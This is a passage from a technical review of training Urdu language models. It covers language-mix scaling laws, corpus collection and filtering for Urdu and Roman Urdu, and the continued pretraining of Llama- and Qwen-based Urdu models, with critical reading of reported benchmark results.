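where $\ell$ is the loss on ordinary text in that language, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each test and language. The fit was close, with an average $R^2$ of 0.93, although it was only 0.68 for Japanese on a test of pronoun resolution. This supports using loss as a guide to accuracy, but every test and language has its own line. A lower loss in Urdu can't be turned into points on an Urdu test without several models and an Urdu version of the test.

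The table shows the language mixes that Cao and colleagues trained models on. The loss is summed over all ten languages, and the accuracy is the average over English, French, Spanish, German and Croatian on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The two columns of English shares differ because the HellaSwag mixes contain only those five languages.

| Mix | English share, ten languages | Total loss | English share, five languages | HellaSwag accuracy |
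|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10.0% | 24.44 | 20.0% | 34.3% |
| Common Crawl proportions | 61.4% | 25.49 | 73.9% | 35.4% |
| FineWeb-2 proportions | 80.6% | 27.13 | 90.3% | 35.5% |
| Best mix according to ShapleyLaw | 26.0% | 24.11 | 95.7% | 35.6% |

Pretraining mixes that were mostly English gave the worst loss but the best HellaSwag scores, largely because the two metrics measure different abilities. Loss on Finnish or Malay text depends on knowing the language's words and spelling, which a model can learn only from that language. HellaSwag tests everyday reasoning, which depends more on general knowledge that a model can learn from English and partly use in other languages.

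The gain is small, though, and it doesn't show that more English improved any other language. The best mix beats equal shares by 1.3 points, and the three English-heavy mixes are within 0.2 points of each other. English is one of the five languages in the average, so a 6.5-point rise in the English score alone could account for the entire gain. HellaSwag was also written in English and translated, so it favours knowledge that English text contains. The mix chosen with ShapleyLaw also still had 4% Croatian, far more than the 0.03% that Urdu usually gets.

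Three of the four other languages in that average, French, Spanish and German, share English's alphabet, language family and much of its vocabulary. Urdu uses a different script, and Cao and colleagues tested no South Asian language. More English text would also teach a model little about subjects that English sources barely cover, such as Urdu literature.

The laws also lead to conflicting mixes. For the ten languages, ShapleyLaw's best mix was 26% English, but the mix that Cao and colleagues derived from the ATLAS formula was only 1.5% English and had a higher total loss than equal shares (25.35 against 24.44). Cao and colleagues developed ShapleyLaw, a rival to ATLAS, and their comparison doesn't show how ATLAS performs when based on its own 774 runs. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the mix based on He and colleagues' law also mostly did worse than equal shares. Guo and colleagues' own mix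 did better than equal shares on most tests, but the gains were small and the models weak. On Global-MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, it scored 31.8%, against 29.1% for equal shares and 30.2% for natural proportions. On a Chinese test it scored lower than equal shares.

Giving each language an equal share of the pretraining data is hard to beat when every language has plenty of text and the goal is good average performance across languages. Urdu lacks that much text, and most developers give English more weight than an equal average would. The choice of mix depends as much on how developers weight the languages as on the scaling law.

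### Training on Urdu alone

UrduLM is at the other extreme, with an entirely Urdu corpus. Naqvi and colleagues trained it from scratch on their 33 GB of text, in three passes totaling 15 to 18 billion tokens. They call it a 100-million-parameter model, but the best-performing version has 134 million because of its larger vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Training used four older Nvidia V100 chips and cost less than \$100 at cloud prices. Their tokenizer, trained only on Urdu, uses 1.11 tokens per word, compared with 1.57 for GPT-4o's.

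The table compares UrduLM with larger multilingual models on four Urdu tasks, with five solved examples in each prompt. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure how much a response overlaps with a reference answer.

| Model | Sentiment, accuracy | Questions without a passage, ROUGE-L | Questions about a passage, ROUGE-L | Grammar correction, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrduLM | 66.6% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.6% | 0.16 | 0.35 | 39.6 |
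| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.2% | 0.17 | 0.42 | 39.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50.2% | 0.12 | 0.47 | 40.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 50.0% | 0.16 | 0.46 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.6% | 0.13 | 0.36 | 40.2 |

Naqvi and colleagues conclude that UrduLM is competitive with models up to 30 times its size. The table supports this for sentiment and for questions without a passage. UrduLM is clearly behind in grammar correction and scores at most half as high as the others on questions about a passage, partly because a small model with a context window of 1,024 tokens has trouble with that task.

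The other models' sentiment scores may reflect their prompts more than their knowledge of Urdu. Three of them scored almost exactly 50%, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer if the test has two equally common labels. Llama 3.2 3B scored 27 points lower than the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, and a difference in their knowledge of Urdu is a hard way to explain that gap. Reporting the invalid-output rate and how often each model chose each label would show what went wrong.

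The scores on the other tasks are also hard to interpret. A faulty sentence and its correction share most of their words, so a model could get a high BLEU score by copying the sentence unchanged, and the comparison needs the score for copying as a baseline. On questions without a passage, all six models score very low, between 0.12 and 0.17, so UrduLM's similar score means little. Naqvi and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the responses to 50 prompts, without any human ratings to check the grades. UrduLM averaged 7.2 out of 10, and the larger models 7.5 to 8.0.

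Still, a few billion tokens of Urdu were enough for UrduLM, a small and cheap model, to come close to Gemma 2 2B on at least one Urdu task. This doesn't show that an all-Urdu corpus is better than a mixed one, because UrduLM also differs from the other models in size, tokenizer, corpus and length of training. A fair test would be to train a second model with the same size, tokenizer design and number of tokens on a corpus that is, say, half Urdu and half English, and compare the two in Urdu.

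Naqvi and colleagues argue for the all-Urdu model by estimating that a 3-billion-parameter model of 100 languages has about 30 million parameters for each, fewer than UrduLM has for Urdu alone. This assumes that each parameter serves only one language, which the measurements in ATLAS contradict. By ATLAS's scaling law, a model needs only about three times as many parameters to make up for learning 100 languages instead of one. If all languages had equal shares, a 3-billion-parameter model of 100 languages would therefore have roughly the capacity of a 1-billion-parameter model of one language. The main weakness of such multilingual models is that they see too little Urdu text.

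UrduLM improved little in its third pass over the corpus, and its loss on held-out text stayed close to its training loss. Naqvi and colleagues read this as a sign that the model had reached its capacity, and they have started training versions with 1 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues' scaling law for Hindi is roughly consistent with this reading, since its model-size term is 0.35 at 134 million parameters and 0.11 at 2 billion.

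The UrduLM corpus also excludes Roman Urdu, because the cleaning step deleted Latin letters. A model trained only on this text cannot learn the spellings people use in messages or the English words they mix in.

Training from scratch is also rarely the most compute-efficient way to get a good Urdu model. Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on one language with models pretrained on many languages and then trained further on that one. The models trained from scratch overtook the others only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. With 5.5 billion tokens of Urdu, reaching that point would take 26 to 51 passes over the corpus. Smaller models reach it earlier, after about 36 billion tokens for a model of UrduLM's size by the study's fitted rule, but that is still twice as many tokens as UrduLM was trained on.

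## Collecting and filtering Urdu and Roman Urdu text

Developers need more usable Urdu text to raise the language's share of a training corpus. They have to find the text, identify its language, remove boilerplate and duplicates, filter out poor pages and check a sample by hand. Each step can let bad text through or discard good text, which is hard to replace because Urdu has only a few billion words online.

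### Finding the text

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots covering 2013 to April 2024. Its Urdu portion has 4.81 million pages and 2.73 billion words, compared with 11.2 billion words of Hindi and 39.7 billion of Persian. The paper gives the Urdu portion's size as 19.93 GB, which matches the 21.4 billion bytes in other counts if a gigabyte is $2^{30}$ bytes. This is about 3 billion tokens with UrduLM's tokenizer and 4.3 billion with GPT-4o's.

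*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) starts from a larger set of raw pages, combining 57 Common Crawl snapshots with older crawls from the Internet Archive, and contains 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Its main size table lists nine European languages besides English, but not Urdu. Those nine have between 1.0 and 2.1 times as many tokens in HPLT 3.0 as in FineWeb-2, so an Urdu portion of roughly 3 to 6 billion words would be in line with them. The group also announced HPLT 4.0, which will include every page from before deduplication and filtering, so Urdu researchers could apply their own rules.

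The 33 GB corpus used to train UrduLM overlaps with FineWeb-2, so adding their sizes would count many pages twice. Naqvi and colleagues took 59% of the UrduLM corpus from two Common Crawl extracts and 17% from machine translation of English pages. The rest came from news sites (10%), existing datasets (9%), scanned books (4%) and blogs (2%). Only a preview of the corpus is public.

Collections made only of Urdu are much smaller. Sketch Engine's *urTenTen* has 329 million words from a 2021 crawl, and its makers checked samples from the websites that supplied 88% of the text. UrMonoCorp, which ÚFAL, a language-technology institute in Prague, released in 2014, has 95.4 million tokens. Two publishers in the Pakistani city of Multan have shared literary texts through Mozilla Data Collective with the authors' approval. The *Rana Printers Urdu Literature Corpus* (2025) has 1.68 million tokens, and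 the *Kaleem Magazine Urdu Corpus* (2025) has about 1.4 million. Together they are about a thousandth the size of FineWeb-2's Urdu text, and their licence forbids commercial use, but they cover the subject in which most models did worst on UrduMMLU.

Many Urdu books are online only as scanned images, which text-recognition software often misreads. Urdu printers use Nastaliq, a sloping style in which letters change shape and stack on top of each other, and several letters differ only in their dots. Naqvi and colleagues used Google's Cloud Vision service to extract text from their books, then corrected the output by hand. The books contain roughly 170 million words, which would take one person about 14,000 hours to read, so the corrections probably covered only a sample.

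### Telling Urdu from its neighbours

A language identifier gives each page a language label and a confidence score. Even an accurate one can fill a small language's corpus with pages in a bigger language. Suppose it recognizes a share $r$ of the Urdu pages in a crawl and wrongly labels a share $f$ of the Persian pages as Urdu. If $s_u$ and $s_p$ are the two languages' shares of the crawl, the precision, or the share of pages labelled Urdu that really are Urdu, is

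$$\text{precision} = \frac{s_u\,r}{s_u\,r + s_p\,f}$$

About 0.03% of Common Crawl's pages are in Urdu and 0.70% are in Persian. If a language identifier finds every Urdu page but mislabels 1% of the Persian pages as Urdu, 19% of the "Urdu" corpus will be Persian. If it mislabels 0.1% of them, about 2% of the corpus will be Persian.

Many pages labelled as smaller Arabic-script languages are actually in other languages. Penedo and colleagues asked native speakers to check 2,000 pages labelled as Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, and only 2.1% were in Gilaki. Keeping only pages with at least one word typical of Gilaki raised the share to 27.2%. The same method barely helped Moroccan Arabic, which went from 1.8% to 4.1%. Urdu should be identified far more accurately, because it has many more pages and uses letters such as ٹ and ے that Persian and Arabic lack. Punjabi is harder to tell apart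 from Urdu, because Pakistanis write it in nearly the same alphabet. Closely related languages are often confused. In HPLT 3.0, readers found that 66% to 75% of the text labelled as Bosnian was in another language, mostly Serbian.

Developers can use the confidence score to discard doubtful pages, but the best cut-off varies by language. In Penedo and colleagues' tests, Arabic models did best with a cut-off above 0.8 and Swahili models with one near 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the Swahili pages. They therefore set each language's cut-off one standard deviation below its median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9.

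### Why so little Roman Urdu gets through

Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, counted the romanized sentences in two multilingual web corpora.

| Corpus | Romanized Hindi | Roman Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| MADLAD-400, before cleaning | 22.6 million sentences | none |
| MADLAD-400, after cleaning | 1.2 million sentences | none |
| GlotCC | 32,400 sentences | 84,600 sentences |

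GlotCC labels Roman Urdu separately and has more of it than of any other romanized Indian language. Assuming 15 words per sentence, that is only about 1.3 million words, or one for every 2,000 words of Urdu script in FineWeb-2. FineWeb-2 identifies languages with GlotLID, which can label a language separately in each script. However, no romanized South Asian language is among FineWeb-2's 80 largest portions, so the corpus has less than 2.4 GB of Roman Urdu.

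MADLAD-400 probably contains Roman Urdu mislabeled as romanized Hindi, because a language identifier can assign only the labels available to it, and romanized Hindi is the closest one. Benton and colleagues illustrate how similar the two are with the word for "complete", which is spelled *sampoorn*, *samporan*, *sampuran* or *sumpoorn* in both languages.

When an identifier does have both labels, the cut-off causes a different problem. Suppose it gives a page a 50% chance of being Urdu and a 45% chance of being Hindi. Together, these give a 95% chance that the page is in one of the two, but a cut-off of 70%, which Google used for its mC4 corpus, discards it. Adding the two probabilities before applying the cut-off would keep the page, and a developer could separate the languages later by website or vocabulary. Benton and colleagues point out that this loss also leads to more, because developers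 train new identifiers on corpora from which the old ones removed romanized text.

Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan (2023) released the first language identifier for romanized Indian languages in *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam*, along with a test set covering 20 of them. The best system identified the language of nearly 99% of sentences in native scripts but 80.4% of those in Latin letters. They had little real romanized text to train on, so they generated it with a program that always spelled a given word the same way. The identifier scored 96.0% on this generated text, almost 16 points more than on sentences that people had romanized.

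Benton and colleagues varied the spelling instead. For every word, their program listed the eight most likely romanizations and picked one at random, choosing likelier spellings more often. A simple classifier trained only on this text raised the average F1 score over the 20 languages from 74.7% to 85.4%, and adding real web text brought it to 88.2%. The average probably overstates performance on Hindi and Urdu, which are among the hardest pairs to separate. The test sentences come from Wikipedia, so they contain none of the abbreviations and English words found in real messages.

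### Boilerplate, lookalike letters and duplicates

Web pages surround their text with menus, links and advertisements. FineWeb-2 and HPLT 3.0 both use a program called Trafilatura to extract the main text, but it fails to remove a lot of this clutter. Speakers of 23 languages read samples of HPLT 3.0 and marked pages with stray menus, cut-off text and similar flaws. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such pages was 20% to 33% in Hindi and 35% to 45% in Persian, while at most 4% of the pages in either sample were in the wrong language. Urdu was not checked, but the Persian result suggests it may have similar problems, since the two languages use nearly the same script.

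Urdu text also needs consistent characters. If someone types کیا ("what") on an Arabic keyboard, the result is كيا, which looks almost the same but has different codes for two of its three letters. *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* notes that some text uses Arabic Presentation Forms, which give each shape of a letter its own code. Unicode normalization fixes Presentation Forms but not the lookalike letters, so Naqvi and colleagues replaced wrong letters using a correction table from UrduHack, an open toolkit for Urdu.

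Cleaning can also damage text. Naqvi and colleagues deleted Latin letters, which removes a word like "Facebook" from an Urdu sentence if the writer typed it in English. Their program also removes the non-breaking space, which some websites put between words. If the program doesn't replace it with an ordinary space, the two words run together.

Characters need fixing before duplicates, because duplicate detection depends on exact matches. The usual method, MinHash, estimates how much two pages overlap:

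$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of short word sequences in the two pages. FineWeb-2 uses five-word sequences. Two copies of a 500-word news report that differ in one word in the middle share 491 of 501 sequences, so $J$ is 0.98. If the copies differ only because one website uses Arabic letters in one word out of 20, a five-word sequence has a 77% chance of matching ($0.95^5$), and $J$ falls to about 0.63. Naqvi and colleagues treat pages as duplicates when $J$ is above 0.9, so they would have kept both copies in the corpus if they had not corrected the letters first.

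### Experiments on filtering

Quality filters are mostly simple rules about repeated words, word length or the share of lines that end in punctuation. Penedo and colleagues tested such rules on nine languages, including Arabic and Hindi but not Urdu. They trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, varying only the training text. The table shows the six languages with scores for every step. Each score is an average over several tests, where 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect result.

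| Language | Language identified only | Duplicates removed | Poor pages removed | Better pages repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |

On average, removing duplicates added about half a point and removing poor pages added two. The filters had rejected a smaller share of pages with a few copies on the web than of pages with one copy or a great many, so the researchers took moderate copying as a sign of quality. In the last step, they showed the model such pages up to ten times, which added another 1.4 points. Results varied by test. In Arabic, accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 36.4% to 43.3% over the whole process, while the score on TyDi QA, a reading test, fell from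 39.5 to 36.5.

When a language has little text, filtering forces a training run of a given length to repeat what is left more often. The Arabic result is encouraging. FineWeb-2 has 32.8 billion Arabic words, so a run of 350 billion tokens must have gone through the filtered text several times, and it still worked better than training on the larger unfiltered pool. But Urdu has less than a tenth as much text as Arabic, and a run of that length would repeat it around 100 times.

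Stricter filtering has not clearly helped. Oepen and colleagues ranked Spanish pages by a quality score and trained three models on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on the lowest-ranked pages did clearly worse than one trained on a random selection, but the model trained on the highest-ranked pages did not do clearly better, perhaps because its text was less varied. French gave a similar result. The amount of removable text in a corpus also does not reliably predict how well models trained on it will perform. *DCAD-2000* (2025) cites a finding that further cleaning could remove 31% of MADLAD-400, yet when Oepen and colleagues compared four corpora over seven European languages, the models trained on MADLAD-400 scored highest, a result they could not explain.

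FineWeb2-HQ is a strictly filtered version of FineWeb-2. Hugging Face lists 5.11 million Persian pages in it, about 9% of the original number, and no Urdu. Keeping the same share of Urdu pages would leave around 240 million words, fewer than urTenTen has. For Urdu, the evidence favours removing only the worst pages.

General rules may also remove the wrong Urdu pages. A rule about punctuation has to recognize the Urdu full stop, which is a short dash. The ghazal, the best-known form of Urdu poetry, has couplets with short lines that often lack punctuation and end in the same repeated phrase, so they resemble the spam that the rules target. Developers should test the filters on a few hundred pages of poetry before running them on everything. FineWeb-2 beat earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, but corpora that specialists had made for one language sometimes beat it. *Fine PT-PT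 Web* (2026) cites three other recent projects in support of language-specific processing.

### Checking a sample by hand

Checking a few hundred pages is enough to find the main problems. If 75 pages in a random sample of 300 contain stray menus, the true share is 25%, give or take five points. If none of the 300 is in the wrong language, the true share is very probably below 1%. For HPLT 3.0, readers checked an average of 348 pages per language.

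Judgements about quality are less reliable than these margins suggest. One reader marked 34% of the pages in the Czech sample as unnatural, while another marked 1%. Readers are also bad at spotting machine-written Urdu. In *HLU*, Ali, Atuhurra and colleagues had people judge whether Urdu texts were written by a person or a language model. The judges were right on 88% of single sentences, 76% of paragraphs and only 35% of whole articles. If about half the articles were machine-written, random guessing would have been more accurate. The decline is odd because longer texts contain more clues.

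The date a page was collected is a better safeguard, because pages that Common Crawl collected before late 2022 can't contain text from ChatGPT or its successors, although they can contain machine translation. Comparing a model trained on older pages with one trained on newer pages would show whether the newer text is worse.

### Native, translated and machine-generated text

Text by Urdu writers has natural grammar and covers Pakistani and Indian subjects, but there isn't much of it. Translation can produce almost any amount of text, including on subjects that the Urdu web lacks. Naqvi and colleagues translated English web pages into Urdu to add educational material. Oepen and colleagues translated about 28 billion tokens of educational English into each of 36 languages, none of them South Asian. Doing the same for Urdu would produce roughly eight times as many words as FineWeb-2 has in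 Urdu.

Translation also introduces errors, and it can't add subjects that English pages don't cover, such as most Urdu literature. Urdu verbs show the gender of the subject, so a system translating "the teacher slept" has to guess whether the teacher is a woman. Oepen and colleagues split documents into passages of up to 1,024 characters before translating them, so the text that reveals the teacher's gender may be in another passage.

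A language model can also write new Urdu text directly, on whatever subject a corpus lacks. A model trained on that text may learn the first model's mistakes, and the first model is likely to be weakest on the subjects with the least Urdu text.

None of these projects trained matched models on the three kinds of text. UrduLM, for example, has no version trained without translations. Oepen and colleagues call their first small experiments with translated text encouraging but want larger studies that test language quality. A useful experiment for Urdu would give every model the same 3 billion tokens of native text and fill the rest of each training run with repeated native text, translations or generated text. Translations would probably help most with the science questions in UrduMMLU and least with those on Urdu literature.

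### Quality and quantity in Fanar 2.0

The language model in Fanar 2.0, a set of Arabic models from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, is the best-known example of choosing data quality over quantity in a language that uses Arabic script. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report in *Fanar 2.0* that it used about 120 billion carefully selected tokens, an eighth as many as Fanar 1.0, yet scored 74.7% on ArabicMMLU, a school-knowledge test, against 67.4% for the earlier model.

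This comparison can't show that better text caused the gain, because the earlier model has 9 billion parameters and builds on Google's Gemma 2, while the new one has 27 billion and builds on Gemma 3. A fairer measure is how much the new model improved on its own starting point. Abbas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B further on three mixtures of text. After each, they ran a short phase called annealing, in which the size of the updates shrinks to zero. The scores are averages over a set of Arabic tests.

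| Model | Tokens in the mixture | Arabic score | Arabic score after annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before further training | none | 63.3% | not applicable |
| Hand-selected text | 50 billion | 63.3% | 65.1% |
| Selected text and educational web pages | 70 billion | 61.1% | 65.0% |
| Selected text and English pages with Arabic translations | 30 billion | 57.3% | 65.6% |
| Final model, a weighted average of three versions | 166 billion in all | 66.6% | not applicable |

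The further training added 3.3 points in total, and the average English score stayed at about 80%. Some of that gain came from annealing and model averaging rather than the choice of text. The table's total of 166 billion tokens is a sixth of Fanar 1.0's trillion, not an eighth.

The smallest mixture, which had the most translated text, did best after annealing. This mildly suggests that more tokens are not always better and that translated text can help. But the three annealed scores are within 0.7 points of each other, and the mixtures differ in both size and content. To test the claim about quality, Abbas and colleagues would have to train the same Gemma model on the same number of tokens of less carefully filtered Arabic.

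Abbas and colleagues argue that quality matters more than quantity when the starting model has already seen trillions of tokens, and that would apply to Urdu too. But the hand-selected mixture was about 45% Arabic. That is more than 22 billion tokens, at least five times all the Urdu in FineWeb-2. Fanar's developers could be selective because they had 410 billion Arabic tokens to choose from.

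## Retraining an existing model on Urdu

Most Urdu models start as an existing open model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download and train further. Meta pretrained it on about 15 trillion tokens, well over a thousand times as much text as FineWeb-2 has in Urdu. The developer of an Urdu model therefore starts with general knowledge and some reasoning ability, and has to add Urdu without losing too much of what the model already learned.

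### The usual procedure

The developer first chooses a starting model, either a base model, which has only been pretrained, or an instruction-tuned model, which already answers questions.

The model then goes through continued pretraining, in which it still learns to predict the next token, but mostly in Urdu text. The same weights serve every language, so an update that improves Urdu can make English worse. If all the text is Urdu, the loss doesn't penalize this decline, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The standard remedy is replay, which means mixing in some English text. Each language contributes to the loss in proportion to its share of the tokens, as in pretraining. If English makes up 7% of the tokens, an update that raises the English loss by 0.1 lowers the total loss only if it also lowers the Urdu loss by more than about 0.0075. This penalty is mild, but the model already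 predicts English well, so the replayed text only has to preserve that ability.

The last stage is instruction tuning, in which the loss covers only the response:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $R$ is the set of token positions in the response. The model receives the request as input, but the loss covers only the response, so training teaches the model to answer requests rather than predict them. A fixed template separates the request from the response, and the trained model works best when users' messages are in the same template.

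### LoRA

Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, in 2021. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Here $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the correction. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves as it did before.

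A typical matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 128, $A$ and $B$ together have 1.05 million numbers, about 6% as many, but the correction can change the matrix along only 128 independent directions out of 4,096. After training, the developer can add the correction to $W$, so the finished model is no larger or slower than the original.

LoRA mainly saves memory. For every weight it changes, the usual training software stores a gradient and two running averages, which take about 10 bytes on top of the 2 bytes for the weight. Changing all 8 billion weights takes about 96 GB, more than the 80 GB on an Nvidia A100, the chip that two of the Urdu projects used. LoRA saves much less time than memory, because every token still has to pass through the whole model.

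Alif and Qalb both report that 14.72% of the parameters were trainable, which is far more than LoRA alone needs. Going by the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA matrices of rank 128 on all the attention and feedforward layers have about 336 million parameters. The total reaches 14.72% only if the projects also trained the embedding table and output layer in full, which adds 1.05 billion. About three quarters of the trained parameters were therefore outside the LoRA matrices. Training these two layers in full makes sense for Urdu, whose tokens are rare in Llama's pretraining text, but it also lets the training alter the entries for English tokens. The trained part needs only about 17 GB of memory on top of the 16 GB for the frozen model.

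### Five Urdu models

| Model | Starting model | Urdu text | Tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrduLLaMA 1.0 (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 128 million tokens | 41,000 instructions and 50,369 translation pairs |
| Alif (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B | 200,000 Wikipedia articles | 105,339 |
| Qalb (2026) | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.84 billion tokens | Urdu instructions from Alif |
| UrduLLaMA 1.1 (2026) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 800 million tokens | 432,000 |
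| Riazi-8B (2026) | Qwen3-8B | Urdu Wikipedia | Translated maths problems with worked solutions |

Shafique, Mehreen and colleagues (2025) describe the cheapest recipe in *Alif*. They trained the model on the Wikipedia articles once, which took 23 hours, and then on the tuning examples twice, which took 16. At \$1.64 an hour for a rented A100, the 39 hours cost \$63.96, with \$37.72 for continued pretraining and \$26.24 for tuning.

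The \$64 covers only the GPU. GPT-4o wrote 51,686 of the tuning examples, or 49%, and 20 Urdu speakers helped correct these and the translated examples for 1,000 Pakistani rupees (about \$3.60) an hour. At one minute each, correcting the GPT-4o examples would take about 860 hours and cost about \$3,100, nearly fifty times the GPU bill. The researchers released the examples, so other projects can reuse them for free.

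For *Qalb*, Hassan, Ahmed and Awais (2026) collected Urdu news, literature, religious books, government documents and social media posts. They added 140 million tokens from the English Wikipedia, so English makes up 7.1% of the 1,980 million tokens. They trained on one A100 GPU with the same LoRA rank (128) and $\alpha$ (32) as Alif, so LoRA multiplies its correction by 32/128 = 0.25.

Qalb's continued pretraining ran for 7,500 steps, each with 128 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. That comes to 1.97 billion tokens, which matches the size of the corpus, so the model must have seen each text about once. Alif's training time gives a rough idea of the cost. If the software cut off each Wikipedia article at 2,048 tokens, Alif trained on at most 410 million tokens in 23 hours. At that speed, Qalb's run would take at least 110 hours, or about \$180.

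A different group made the UrduLLaMA models. *UrduLLaMA 1.0* (2025) describes the first version. Tahir, Shams and colleagues (2026) describe version 1.1 in *Instruction-Tuned Urdu LLMs*. It was trained on six times as much Urdu text and about ten times as many instructions. They also made a smaller version from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They used LoRA for the instruction tuning.

Riazi-8B, from June 2026, is the only one of the five with a narrow purpose, mathematics (*riazi* in Urdu). The sample question on azherali's page for the model asks how many chocolates each of five children gets if they share 20 equally. The page also lists an intermediate model, Riazi-8B-CPT, from the continued pretraining stage. If both versions are available, anyone could test them on the same Urdu questions to see what each stage contributed, which is harder to do with the other projects.

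### Which model to start from

Four of the five projects started from Llama 3.1 8B or its instruction-tuned version. That was probably a sensible choice in early 2025, but UrduMMLU suggests that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, has more knowledge useful to Urdu speakers. Tabassum and colleagues report both models' scores by subject. The figures below appear to come from the runs with English instructions.

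| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 44.3% | 76.0% | +31.7 |
| Maths | 44.9% | 75.6% | +30.7 |
| Chemistry | 45.0% | 66.9% | +21.9 |
| Urdu grammar | 46.4% | 51.7% | +5.3 |
| Islamic studies | 46.8% | 50.9% | +4.1 |
| Urdu literature | 28.2% | 30.8% | +2.6 |
| Pakistan studies | 48.0% | 45.2% | −2.8 |

Qwen3-8B is far ahead in science and about level in the subjects that depend on Urdu texts. A developer who cares about school science could gain 20 to 30 points by starting from Qwen3-8B, before any retraining. Much of a good maths score for Riazi-8B would also come from Qwen, so only a comparison with Qwen3-8B can show what the Urdu training added. In Urdu literature, both starting models score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so neither gives a developer much to build on.

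The tokenizer also matters when choosing a base model, because extra tokens make the model more expensive to train and use. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 both need about three times as many tokens for Urdu as for English. Google's Gemma 3 family has a better tokenizer for most languages, and Gemma 3 12B had the best average in UrduBench, so it looks like a good candidate. None of the five projects started from it.

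The other decision is whether to start from a base model or an instruction-tuned one. Alif and Qalb started from the base version of Llama, and the UrduLLaMA projects started from the Instruct version. Because these models also differ in training text, instruction data and tests, their results can't show which starting point is better.

The best evidence comes from Basque. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained 17 controlled variants of the 8B Llama model. They started each from Llama 3.1 8B, the same model after continued pretraining on Basque, or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then trained it on some combination of Basque text, English instructions and Basque instructions. The tests were benchmarks and a public comparison in which 1,680 Basque speakers gave 12,890 judgements on pairs of responses.

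Versions built from the instruction-tuned model did better than those built from the base model, probably because Meta's tuning used far more material than anyone has in Basque, and much of what the model learned from it carries over. Basque is a reasonable stand-in for Urdu because both have little text in Common Crawl, about 1/1,000 as much as English for Basque and 1/1,400 for Urdu. But Basque uses Latin letters, and the study covers only one model family.

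However, instruction tuning seems to lower scores on Urdu grammar, as UrBLiMP showed for Gemma 3, so an instruction-tuned model may start with slightly worse Urdu. Continued pretraining on Urdu text might fix this. Running Alif's recipe again from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would test both possibilities for about another \$64 of GPU time.

### How much Urdu text

In the Basque study, the versions trained on Basque text did much better than those trained without it, by up to 12 points of accuracy on the Basque benchmarks when the training included no Basque instructions. For models that had already had continued pretraining on Basque, training on the same text again helped little and sometimes did harm. The corpus had 4.3 million documents and about 3.5 billion Llama tokens, nearly twice the size of Qalb's Urdu text.

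Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining*. They retrained three models on three groups of languages with four kinds of data, for a total of 36 combinations. The table shows how well Llama 3.1 8B sorted news headlines into seven topics before and after retraining, with languages divided into three groups by how much translated text is available for them.

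| Languages | Before | After text in single languages | After pairs of translated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 76.6% | 64.2% | 71.4% |
| Medium-resource | 65.9% | 52.5% | 64.1% |
| Low-resource | 56.9% | 52.0% | 62.9% |

Training on ordinary text made the model worse at this task in every language group, including the low-resource one. The amount of text could explain why this differs from the Basque result. Li and colleagues used 87 to 100 million tokens for five or six languages at a time. That is around 17 million tokens per language, about 1/200 of the Basque corpus. A model trained for two passes over so little text may lose more of its old abilities than it gains in new ones. The languages in each group were also mostly unrelated, so training on them together may have hindered learning. The studies also used different tests, and nobody has repeated either design with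 the other's amount of text.

UrduLLaMA 1.0 was retrained on 128 million tokens, which is closer to the amounts that did harm in that study, while the amount used for Qalb is closer to that in the Basque study. Alif is somewhere between them. If articles were cut off, it used at most 410 million tokens, and probably far fewer because many Urdu Wikipedia articles are short.

Qalb's training record suggests that each additional billion tokens lowers the loss by less. The loss started at 1.07. After 2,500 steps, a third of the run, the perplexity was 2.35, which corresponds to a loss of 0.85, and after 7,500 steps it was about 2.20, a loss of 0.79. The first third of the text therefore lowered the loss by about 0.22 and the other two thirds by about 0.07. But loss on Urdu text doesn't measure accuracy on Urdu questions, and a model probably learns common spellings and word endings early and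 facts about Pakistan more slowly.

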